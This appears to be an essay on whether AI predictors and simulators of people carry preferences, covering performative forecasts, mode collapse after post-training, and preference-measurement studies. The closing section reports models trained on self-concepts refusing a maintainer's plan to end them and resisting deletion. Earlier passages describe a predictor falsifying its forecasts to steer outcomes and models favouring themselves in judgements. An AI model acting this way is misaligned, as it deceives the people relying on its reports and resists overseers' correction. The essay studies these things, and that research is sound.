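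The result also depends on how finely we describe the future. Suppose calm has one predictable aftermath, while a run could lead to any of four equally likely ones. If we count the aftermath as well, the entropy is 0.46 for a forecast of a 10% chance of a run and 1.43 for a forecast of 99%, so the rule now selects the forecast of a run. The predictor doesn't need to prefer either outcome, but someone has to decide which differences between futures count. A designer could use that decision to get a particular result, and this choice would be harder to notice than an explicit instruction to avoid runs.

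Maximising entropy may also fail to keep the predictor's own goals out. One defender of goal agnosticism, the idea that a system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, concedes this. A predictor that takes into account its answer's effect on the outcome could still narrow the possibilities to serve a goal, even if it then selects the highest-entropy answer consistent with its information. For example, the rule relies on the predictor's own account of how readers will respond. If the predictor falsely reports that announcing 10% would lead to a 40% chance of a run, 10% is excluded as inaccurate before the rule compares the remaining forecasts.

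The same defender considered having the predictor report what it would say if it knew that it had no influence, but he came to doubt this too, because different possible predictors might reason alike and settle on the same self-serving answer without communicating. He recommends additional training pressure that gives developers more control over the forecasts. He concedes that the rule alone doesn't exclude such behaviour, but this doesn't mean that a predictor is likely to behave this way. If training has given the predictor no goals, it has no reason to falsify the list.

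Finally, the code could draw one of the accurate forecasts at random. This comes closest to what Anna does with her cans, and it needs no preference between the outcomes in the predictor, the code or the designers. But when the accurate forecasts are a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run, a random draw makes the overall chance 50%, when the designers could have had 10%. A random draw suits options that are equally good, which these forecasts are not, even though they are equally accurate. Designers who knew this and still used the draw would be showing a preference, because they would be treating neutrality as more important than the bank's customers.

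### People who read a simulation of themselves

A prediction has performative effects, meaning that it changes what it predicts, only if someone reads it or acts on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, is therefore too broad in holding that these effects occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. People can be affected by a forecast they haven't read. If a shop simulates its customers and then stocks only the soup that the simulated customers bought, the real customers will buy that soup too. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats releasing a prediction as an intervention on the person it concerns and gives the example of Zillow, a property website whose house price estimates affect sale prices.

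It is much more common for a forecast to affect behaviour than for several different forecasts to be accurate. Anna followed her app on half of her visits, for example, and 60% was still the only accurate forecast. Several forecasts can be accurate only if people respond strongly to the forecast, at least over part of its range. This can happen when each reader's best action depends on what the others do, as in a bank run, or when a single reader has no preference of her own to limit the forecast's effect on her.

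Suppose Anna now follows the app on every visit. If it predicts with certainty that she will take the left can, she does, and the same goes for the right can. If it gives each can a 50% chance, it picks one for her at random, so that forecast is accurate too. The 50% forecast has an expected loss of 0.693, while either certain forecast has a loss of zero. A predictor that aims for a low loss therefore has no preference between the cans, but it prefers a certain forecast to a 50% one. If the shelf held mushroom soup, which she hates, she would ignore the app and only one forecast would be accurate.

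More is at stake for someone like the person in Joseph Raz's example, who could become a lawyer or a clarinettist and ranks neither career above the other. If she asks an AI system to simulate her life in ten years and follows whatever she reads, a prediction of either career could come true. The rule of announcing the less harmful future doesn't help if neither career is worse for anyone. Choosing the prediction at random would let chance decide her career. The rule of committing least about the future works better here than it did for the bank, because a forecast that gives each career an even chance leaves the decision to her.

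A language model that only writes a story about her will describe her becoming either a lawyer or a clarinettist, perhaps chosen at random, and she may follow that career. This process need not involve a preference for either one. That could change if developers trained the model on readers' reports of whether their simulations came true. Such training would reward stories that people later act out, and the model could earn that reward by becoming more persuasive as well as by understanding its readers better.

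## How language models pick between equal options and reproduce human choices

A language model can imitate Anna's choice between two identical cans by picking left and right equally often. Whether a particular model does so depends on its training. Post-training tends to leave models with favoured answers, which they give far more often than other answers that would do just as well. This could make a simulation of people less accurate or more accurate, because people have favourites too. Favouring an answer does not by itself show that a model has a preference, which here means a disposition that guides behaviour.

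### Random numbers and games

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10, with every number equally likely. They compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions of each. One version had received only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on sample answers. The other three had also undergone direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better-rated one.

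Each model gave 1,500 valid answers. The post-trained models favoured 7, as people do when asked for a random number, and Meta's own post-trained version, Llama-Instruct, answered 7 most of the time. The base models' answers were much more evenly spread, though 7 was their most common answer too. On a standard measure of unevenness, the post-trained models scored about ten or more times as high as the base models.

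West and Potts also asked for ten random numbers in a row. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain on average

11 × [1 − (10/11)¹⁰] ≈ 6.8

different numbers, so about three draws repeat an earlier one. Only about one list in 650 has no repeats. The base models most often produced three repeats, as a fair process does, while every post-trained model most often produced none. People avoid repeats as well, because a list with repeats looks less random to them.

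In some games, predictable players are at a disadvantage. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors against a program that could read their probabilities and always played the move most likely to win. They also had the models hide in one of seven places while a similar program searched the place the model was most likely to choose. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the larger models, which have 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

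| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Full Tulu recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The post-trained models were also more predictable after winning or drawing a round than after losing one. West and Potts note that people often grow more confident in the same way.

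All of these tests compare the models with ideal randomness, but a simulation of Anna should match how people in her position would answer. If a quarter of them would say 7, a faithful simulator should say it a quarter of the time, and one that picked every number equally often would be less accurate. West and Potts show that post-training makes models worse at being random, but they did not collect answers from people, so their results don't show how far it moves models from human behaviour.

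### Open-ended questions

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the same narrowing in requests that real users make. From a collection of about 26,000 open-ended prompts, they took 100, such as requests for a motto or a product description, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. Software converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning and used them to score how similar the answers were, with 1 for a perfect match. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a social media page about success. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river.

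Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the problem. Randomly paired answers have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but such pairs usually answer unrelated prompts, and Jiang and colleagues say this figure only gives a sense of the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs were above 0.8 under one sampling method, which is still roughly two to three times the share Schaeffer and colleagues found.

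The critique by Schaeffer and colleagues also found that models favour the river as a metaphor for time. It appeared in 81% of the 750 answers they collected from 15 newer models, and in 90% of the original answers they reanalysed. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most language models would say, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

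Neither study collected usable human answers, which is a more serious gap. People have compared time to a river since at least the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so a model that uses the metaphor 80% of the time may be copying them faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with people recruited online, but left out the results because they suspected that a language model had written most of the replies.

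There is good evidence that models often vary less than people, though not on every task. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers in standard creativity tests resemble one another much more than people's answers do, even after allowing for how the answers are structured. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared ratings of emotions across cultures and found an average correlation of 0.72 between two models, but 0.47 between models and people. Some models' ratings varied as much as people's or more in particular cases, such as friendly feelings among simulated people from Mexico and Chile.

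### How raters' tastes can narrow a model

The poems in West and Potts's study suggest one cause. People compared poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model and two of its post-trained versions, on four topics. They rated the base model's poem the most original on every topic, but never the most pleasant. When asked which poem they preferred, they chose one by a post-trained model on three of the four topics. Preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so training a model to please these raters would do little to encourage originality.

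Raters may also prefer familiar answers more generally. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters tend to favour answers that base models give a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias.

A short calculation shows how such a bias narrows a model. Post-training often rewards answers that raters like but penalises the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. If p(x) is the original probability of answer x, r(x) its reward and λ the weight on the penalty, the new probabilities q should make

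Σ q(x) r(x) − λ Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)]

as large as possible. Dividing by λ turns this into the earlier formula, expected reward plus entropy, with a reward of r(x)/λ + ln p(x). The best distribution is therefore

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp[r(x)/λ]

Suppose that all the answers are equally good and raters respond only to typicality, so that r(x) = a ln p(x). Then

q(x) ∝ p(x)^(1 + a/λ)

If Anna takes the left can 60% of the time and a/λ is 4, the model will write "left" 88% of the time. An exact tie stays at 50%. On this account, raters' liking for typical text exaggerates the base model's existing favourites rather than creating new ones, which fits with 7 being the base models' most common number too.

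Typicality bias alone would have the same effect as lowering the temperature, here to one fifth, so raising the temperature should undo it. West and Potts tested this on the smaller models by raising the temperature until each post-trained model's next token was at least as unpredictable as the base model's. The post-trained models still chose numbers less evenly than the base model, and much of the added randomness produced output that wasn't a valid number. Post-training must therefore have done more than exaggerate differences in the base model's probabilities.

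Mistakes in the reward are another possible cause. Developers usually train a second network, a reward model, to predict what raters would say. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and found that reward models agreed less with people when the answers were similar in quality. A reward model may score one answer higher than another that people consider equally good. Under the formula, if the scores differ by 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the higher-scoring answer becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other.

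The training method also matters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it, which matches the order of the models in the games above. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* reports that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to reduce a model's variety. Fine-tuning can bring a model closer to the people or texts it should match, whether it starts out too varied or too uniform. Training after the base stage therefore does not always harm simulation.

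### Telling a copied habit from a trained one

If a model takes the left can 80% of the time, it may be copying people, showing an effect of post-training, or reacting to the order or labels of the options. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the last. Most models favoured option C when given four options with nothing written in them, so only the label or its position could have influenced the choice.

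The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Test | Habit copied from people | Effect of post-training | Effect of label or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the matching base model | The base model has the same skew | The base model has less skew | Either is possible |
| Compare with people given the same task | The rates match | The rates differ | The rates match only by chance |
| Swap the labels or the order | The skew stays with the content | The skew stays with the content | The skew follows the label or position |
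| Simulate people with different habits | The skew changes with the person | The skew tends to persist | The skew tends to persist |

The order of options also influences people, so if the people being simulated saw the left can first, the test should present it to the model first too.

Several causes can also act together. Suppose a model takes the left can 80% of the time when the prompt mentions it first and 50% when the prompt mentions it second. The log-odds of "left" are 1.386 and 0. If the can and the order have separate, additive effects on the log-odds, their sum is 1.386 and their difference is 0, so each contributes 0.693. Without the effect of order, the model would take the left can 67% of the time. Researchers should then compare this figure with how often people and the base model take the left can.

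Models' tendency to pick the number 7 seems to have more than one cause. People and base models both favour it, which suggests that models learned the tendency from text. Post-training then made it much stronger. The cause of the river metaphor is less clear. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether it comes from pretraining text, post-training or models learning from one another's output.

### Matching a crowd and matching one person

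Suppose 100 shoppers visit a shop, of whom 60 buy tomato soup and 40 buy mushroom. A simulator that knows nothing else about them can give each simulated shopper a 60% chance of buying tomato. It will reproduce the totals well, but it will match an individual shopper's choice only

0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

of the time. A simulator that always says "tomato" matches 60% of the shoppers, although its simulated shop sells no mushroom soup at all. If researchers score only the share of correct guesses, they will therefore favour a simulator with one favoured answer. Log loss would penalise it severely, because it treats 40 of the purchases as impossible.

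More information about each shopper can solve both problems. If each shopper always buys the same soup and the simulator has a record of which one, it gets all 100 choices and the totals right.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) tested how much such knowledge helps in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to GPT-4o, a post-trained OpenAI model, and had it answer questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, these agents gave the same answer as the real person about 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their answers about 81% of the time. The agents were thus about 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers, compared with about 71% for agents that knew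 only demographic facts such as age and sex.

The post-trained model matched individuals impressively well. But the study compared kinds of information about a person, so we can't tell whether a base model with the same transcripts would have done better or worse. The survey score also counts correct answers, so an agent would not lower its score by always giving a person's single most likely answer.

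*A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (Marcel Binz and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a model made by further training the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. On participants who were not in the training data, Centaur's average log loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the base model and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This is like giving a 64% probability to whatever the person did, compared with 56% for the base model and 57% for the psychologists' models.

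Centaur's extra training consisted only of predicting what people chose, and no rater judged which choices were good. The result therefore shows that further training can improve a simulator considerably while rewarding only the answers people actually gave.

Critics doubt that Centaur works like a human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that it can recall far longer strings of digits than any person could. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some of the experiments with an order to always answer with one particular letter. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often went on predicting the original participants' choices. It may rely partly on patterns in the choices themselves, such as a tendency to repeat an option that has just earned a reward. These objections concern whether Centaur explains human thought and would cope with new tasks, but they don't show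 that having its own preferences would improve its predictions.

### Base models as mixtures of people

The most direct comparison of base and post-trained models as simulators comes from Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. They describe a base model as a mixture of many possible speakers. If u is the next thing someone says, c is the conversation so far and z stands for a kind of speaker, then

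p(u | c) = Σ p(u | c, z) p(z | c)

where the sum runs over all kinds of speaker. (Kang and colleagues write it as an integral.) In the soup example, the two kinds are people who buy tomato and people who buy mushroom. At first the model gives tomato a probability of 60%. If the conversation mentions that Anna ordered a mushroom risotto yesterday, mushroom buyers become more likely and the forecast changes. The same model can therefore match a crowd when it knows little and a particular person when it knows more. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training weakens this ability because it teaches the model to speak in a single voice.

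Kang and colleagues tested the idea on five collections of English conversations, including Reddit discussions, people's chats with AI assistants and telephone-style restaurant and hotel bookings. The models had to continue a conversation as one of the people in it, and the human baseline was what that person actually wrote next. The models were matching pairs of base and post-trained versions with between 7 and 24 billion parameters.

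One score was perplexity, which is the exponential of the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 13 means that a model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. These are the results for three pairs on Reddit:

| Model | Perplexity of the person's real reply | Perplexity of the model's own reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 |
| Mistral 24B, post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 |
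| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, post-trained | 32.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 |

The detailed results cover six pairs on all five collections, and the base model predicted the real reply better in all 30 comparisons. A perfect imitator would predict its own replies about as well as people's. The post-trained Qwen models are far from this, because they predict their own replies very well but not people's. The base models come much closer, though on Reddit they predict their own replies less well than the human ones.

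Kang and colleagues used a score called MAUVE to measure how closely the models' text matched that of a crowd of people. The score is near 1 when two collections of text cover the same range in similar proportions. On Reddit, the base models scored 0.96 to 0.97, while the post-trained models scored between 0.41 and 0.90. The base model did better in 28 of the 30 comparisons, and both exceptions were Qwen2.5 models on the booking conversations. Qwen2.5 was also an exception in how often simulated customers made requests, gave information or said thank you, with its post-trained versions slightly closer to real customers.

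The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of post-training. Base models received only the conversation, as if continuing a document, while post-trained models were also told to act as the user. Some of the difference in results may be due to these prompts. The models were also fairly small, so the results might not hold for the most capable systems, whose base versions the public usually can't test.

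In one experiment, post-trained models playing a traveller made the traveller's preferences much more prominent than real people did. The traveller received a private list of wishes for a trip, such as outdoor seating because of COVID, and then had to plan it with a partner. When the partner opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?", the real person and a base model both replied that things were fine, while the post-trained model asked for places that were COVID-friendly and had outdoor seating. An automatic annotator counted an average of 0.9 wishes per message from real people, 0.9 to 1.2 from base models and 2.8 to 6.6 from post-trained models. Kang and colleagues warn that some of this gap arose because post-trained models copied the wording of the list, which made their wishes easier to detect.

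A simulator can also seem more human than people while being less accurate. Kang and colleagues discuss a version of the Turing test in which judges see a person's replies and a machine's and decide which is which. The judges took a GPT model for the human 70% of the time. Judges who couldn't tell the two apart should be right half the time, so these judges were detecting a difference but mislabelling it. A machine can exploit this by always giving the reply that seems most human, whereas real people also say things that sound odd.

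### When favoured answers help

In what Kang and colleagues call a tandem model, a base model writes several possible replies and a post-trained model selects among them without changing any words. They report that tandem models had the best accuracy and variety overall, though the results were uneven. With a Mistral base model, selection raised the MAUVE score from 0.67 to 0.87 on the booking conversations but lowered it from 0.97 to 0.93 on Reddit. With a Qwen3 base model, selection lowered the bookings score from 0.71 to 0.40. A selector can remove replies that make no sense in context, but it can also remove the variety that made the base model accurate.

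*Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) seems to provide stronger evidence that training on favoured answers helps. The study used simulated towns like the one in which an agent planned a Valentine's Day party. Eight software engineers watched agents prepare for social events and, at each step, chose the best of three suggestions from GPT-4o or wrote their own. Their choices produced about 57,000 pairs of accepted and rejected outputs. Training three smaller models on these pairs improved the models' scores on ten new events, mostly through supervised fine-tuning on the accepted outputs.

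However, the scores came from two language models that judged whether agents turned up on time, stayed in role and pursued their goals. The engineers had also looked for feasible steps that would advance an agent's goal. Real people forget appointments and wander off, so an agent that improves on these measures may become less like them. The study also doesn't show how base models would have done, because Gao and colleagues trained models that had already been through post-training.

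The same data include a small test of whether a model's ranking of options matches human choices. GPT-4o ranked its own three suggestions at every step. The engineers picked its top-ranked suggestion 40% of the time for decisions about what an agent should do, 35% for what to say, and 31% for plans. Guessing would match their choices about 33% of the time, so GPT-4o's ranking was a poor guide to what they would pick.

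### Whether accurate simulation needs preferences

None of these experiments shows that a simulator needs preferences of its own. Among models used on their own, those that had learned only to predict text were generally the best at continuing people's conversations, and Centaur improved by learning only to predict choices. Tandem models, which include a post-trained selector, did better still by Kang and colleagues' overall assessment, but selecting a reply that fits a conversation doesn't require a preference about anything outside it. Simulators do have to represent people's preferences, as Andreas's work on language models suggested, but representing a preference is different from having one. The experiments also don't prove that base models have no preferences. A network that had picked up a fear of death from its training text could still predict soup purchases very well, and none of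 these researchers tested for such preferences.

There is much stronger evidence that favoured answers can harm accuracy, at least in predicting the variety of people's behaviour and the exact words a person will use next. But this harm need not come from a preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes how strongly it favours predictable writing when it acts as a judge. If models wrote typical text because they had come to value it, we would expect their judgements to shift as well, so the loss of variety looks more like a habit than a preference.

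In the coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues, a post-trained model's forecasts of a fair coin favoured the Assistant's preferred tasks. This is the best evidence that something closer to a preference can reduce accuracy, but it is one experiment on one model, and the forecasts concerned the model's own next task rather than a person's choices.

A better test would give a base model a single preference, such as preferring dice problems to cookery questions, while keeping the rest of its output as varied as before. Researchers could then check how accurately it forecasts coin flips that decide its next task, and how accurately it forecasts strangers' soup purchases. If only the coin forecasts became less accurate, a simulator could have preferences and still be reliable about most people most of the time. If the soup forecasts also became less accurate, there would be a much stronger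 reason to keep preferences out of simulators.

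## Whether the preferences measured in language models belong to the system

Researchers must know that a model has a preference before they can find out whether it distorts the model's forecasts. They usually measure preferences by having language models choose between outcomes, and the answers are often consistent. But consistent answers could come from the network's own ranking of the outcomes or from that of a character it is writing. Until the last part of this section, "preference" means a disposition that guides behaviour.

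Suppose a model answers that it prefers dice problems to cookery questions. If the preference belongs to the system, it should persist through irrelevant changes, such as translating the question or swapping the order of the options. It should also affect the model's answers when it plays someone who doesn't share the preference. If real chefs would choose the dice problem 5% of the time and the model playing a chef chooses it 20% of the time, the extra 15 points may come from the model's own preference. They may also come from a mistaken idea of chefs, so researchers would need to test many personas. A change in the model's answers when it plays a chef is little evidence that it lacks the preference, because an actress also gives her character's answers while keeping her own tastes.

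A real preference should also respond to stakes. If a model likes dice problems and gives up one point for a short one, it should give up at least as much for a longer one. Finally, the preference should affect what the model does as well as what it answers.

### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They usually repeated each prompt ten times. They also swapped the order of the outcomes and averaged the results.

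They then looked for a single set of utilities that would explain the choices. In their model, the utility of an outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Φ converts the gap between the means into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 84% if each variance is ½. If utilities fitted to some of the choices also predict the rest, the choices are consistent with a single ranking.

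These predictions became more accurate as models got larger. Cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% in the largest models. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the networks' internal states, again more accurately in larger models. When the largest models answered questions in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

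Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To calculate such rates, the researchers fitted a curve to each country's lives:

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of people saved. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. Suppose the difference in b is 0.23. If a is 1, the rate is only 1.26 lives to one, but if a is 0.1, it is ten to one. A model that pays little attention to the numbers can therefore produce a shocking exchange rate from a slight leaning towards one country. The rate alone doesn't tell us which of these is happening.

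A program can also produce a perfectly consistent ranking without caring about any outcome. If it always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, its choices never form a cycle, and swapping the options doesn't affect them. But its ranking would usually change if the options were translated. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and a smaller version of it in seven languages. They also added typing errors, rephrased the question, changed the labels and placed the question after long software logs. The rankings stayed very similar, which is good evidence that these two models respond to the meaning of the options.

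### When a model has to choose

A model could respond consistently to the meaning of the options and still be picking one without preferring it. Suppose that a model allowed to say "equal" would say so 90% of the time, choose x 8% of the time and choose y 2% of the time. If the researchers remove "equal" and the other two answers keep their relative probabilities, the model will choose x 80% of the time. A slight tendency towards x now looks like a firm preference. If this happens across hundreds of pairs, it can produce a complete ranking of outcomes that the model hardly distinguishes. Forcing a choice can also hide a person's lack of a ranking in experiments on people.

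The order of the options can also produce a ranking. If a model always answers "A" and the researchers always put the outcome that comes earlier on a fixed list first, the model will seem to rank the whole list from top to bottom, with no cycles. If they order each pair at random, a quarter of all groups of three will form cycles on average, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

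Averaging over both orders removes the false ranking, but it can hide a weak preference. Suppose a model's preference for x adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing it, and its habit of answering "A" adds 3 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. The model will choose x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% of the time when x comes second. The average is 55%, but without the habit the model would choose x 73% of the time.

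Mazeika and colleagues reply that models express indifference by answering "A" in both orders when they have to choose. GPT-4o did this when the options were $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was raised to $10,000, and the car when it was lowered to $1,000. Across many models, averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices.

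The car example shows that a fixed answer in one comparison is compatible with clear preferences in others, but it doesn't establish indifference. Someone who can't compare a car with $3,000 may still prefer $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. A better test would be to raise the money slightly, say to $3,050, because an indifferent chooser should then take it. The improvement in fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging would cancel a habit unrelated to indifference as well.

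*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared two scales for rating the lives of people from different countries. On the four-point scale, a model had to favour one side, and the answers produced a hierarchy of countries like the one in *Utility Engineering*. The five-point scale had a neutral midpoint that let the model favour neither side, and the scores were much more uniform across countries.

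*Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the extra answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When asked directly about their preferences, the models used these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Results varied more in scenarios meant to reveal preferences through choices. Llama models still mostly chose a side, Gemma-3-4B answered "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time, and versions of Mistral-3-8B gave a neutral answer almost every time. A model may answer "Depends" because it has no ranking or because the question left out something important.

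*Mind the Gap* excluded neutral answers when building its rankings, because too many ties would have made the rankings impossible to compare. This is reasonable for that purpose, but it means the rankings rest on the minority of cases in which some models gave a non-neutral answer.

A neutral option can also hide a preference. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny valuing one country's people more highly when asked outright, even though its choices imply that it does. Post-training could easily teach a model to give the polite answer. To distinguish politeness from indifference, researchers could keep the neutral option and make the numbers of lives unequal. A model that values all lives equally should then choose to save five Americans over one Japanese person instead of calling the options equal.

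So neither a forced choice alone nor a neutral answer can establish whether a model prefers one outcome. But the neutral-option studies show that the size of a measured preference can depend heavily on which answers the model is allowed to give.

### Making one option better

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' rankings stay consistent when an option improves. The researchers took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most attractive. They kept 100 of these sets after people and another language model had checked them. They compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, with ten trials in each order. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should never choose it less often against the same alternative.

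The table shows how often three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed this test on all seven versions.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest did worse than the mid-sized one in both conditions. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are, and that coherence doesn't simply grow with capability.

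The test is strict, as they acknowledge, because a single small dip means failure. Each ladder has seven versions, and so six steps. If the steps are independent, a model that gets 95% of them right will pass only 0.95⁶, or 74%, of ladders, which is about GPT-5.4 Mini's score with reasoning. A pass rate of 41.3% corresponds to getting about 86% of steps right. The models may therefore track improvements fairly well most of the time and still fail many ladders.

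Some failures may not be contradictions. Suppose Anna has no ranking between tomato and mushroom soup. One day she picks tomato, and the next day she picks mushroom even though the tomato comes with a coupon. She hasn't contradicted herself if neither pick expressed a preference. A model with gaps in its ranking would fail the ladder test in the same way. Adding a "no preference" answer would help to distinguish gaps from contradictions.

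Researchers can also allow for mistakes when they estimate preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a utility function together with a rate of random lapses. In a simple form, the probability of choosing option c from n options is

P(c) = (1 − ε) exp[βU(c)] / Σ exp[βU(c′)] + ε/n

where ε is the chance of a lapse and β measures reliability, as before. If ε is 0.2, even an overwhelming preference between two options shows up as only 90%. The method estimates preferences both from a battery of 15 choice tests and from play in games, so researchers can check whether a model that favours fairness in a questionnaire also acts on it in a game. A lapse rate doesn't solve the problem of gaps, though, since it still assumes that the model has a complete ranking when it isn't making mistakes.

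### Preferences that follow an assigned identity

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues also had a model answer as various American politicians. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The same network can therefore produce very different rankings depending on the persona. The ranking it gives without a named persona may belong to the network or to the Assistant.

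In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) changed a model's identity more directly. They tested whether eight models favour themselves, using 72 experiments and about 41,000 queries. In the main task, a model wrote one of two names beside each word in a list of good and bad words. GPT-4o, accessed through its public website, matched words in its own favour 90% of the time against Claude and 98% of the time against Google's Gemini. Claude and Gemini favoured themselves about as strongly.

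The effect disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through the API, where the figures were 51% and 53%. The website gives the model a hidden instruction that includes its name, but the API doesn't. Adding one line that told the model it was ChatGPT brought the preference back, at 91% and 94%. When the line said it was Gemini, the model favoured GPT over Gemini for only 0.2% of the words. Models given the invented name "Kingo" favoured Kingo.

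Lehr and colleagues also tested more practical judgements by posing as executives or hospital staff and asking models to rate a security product, a medical chatbot, and a job applicant who had praised one model and dismissed another. The models gave significantly higher ratings to whatever matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but the answers varied so little that an option matching the model's identity had a 65.6% chance of getting the better rating.

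The researchers then told the models to be neutral and unbiased. In the word task, Gemini's bias didn't change and GPT-4o's fell only slightly. In the practical judgements, the figure fell from 65.6% to 64.9%. Lehr and colleagues take this as evidence against role-play, because a model that was only playing a role should have changed its answers when the role became that of an unbiased judge. They add that both models linked "me" with good words even without an assigned name.

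This argument doesn't rule out that the preference belongs to a character. People who try to be fair still tend to favour themselves, so a convincing character who believes it is ChatGPT might do so too. The experiments show that GPT-4o's network has no fixed preference for GPT, because one false sentence reverses it. A more general disposition to favour whatever the model takes "I" to mean persists. That disposition could belong to the network, or the network could have learned that nearly every human character has it.

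Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, varied what "I" means to a model. They trained five versions of each of five openly available models, each version on 1,200 short dialogues in which the model says what it is. One version learned that it is its weights (the numbers that make up the network), another that it is the running process, and the others that it is its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements. Hao and Ho use "base" to mean a model without this extra training, not one trained only to predict text.

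The researchers then described a maintainer who wants to end one of these things and keep the rest. Each version became more likely to refuse if the plan would end whatever it had learned to identify with:

| The model learned that it is its | Increase in refusals, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Running process | 52 |
| Weights | 45 |
| Model family | 27 |
| Preferences | 24 |
| Goal | 8 |

For the other attributes, 14 of the 20 changes were in the opposite direction, so the training had not simply made the models more stubborn. The models also applied the idea consistently in new situations. Those that identified with their weights tended to resist having them deleted, but they agreed to a shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would carry on elsewhere, compared with only 18% if an unrelated model would take over.

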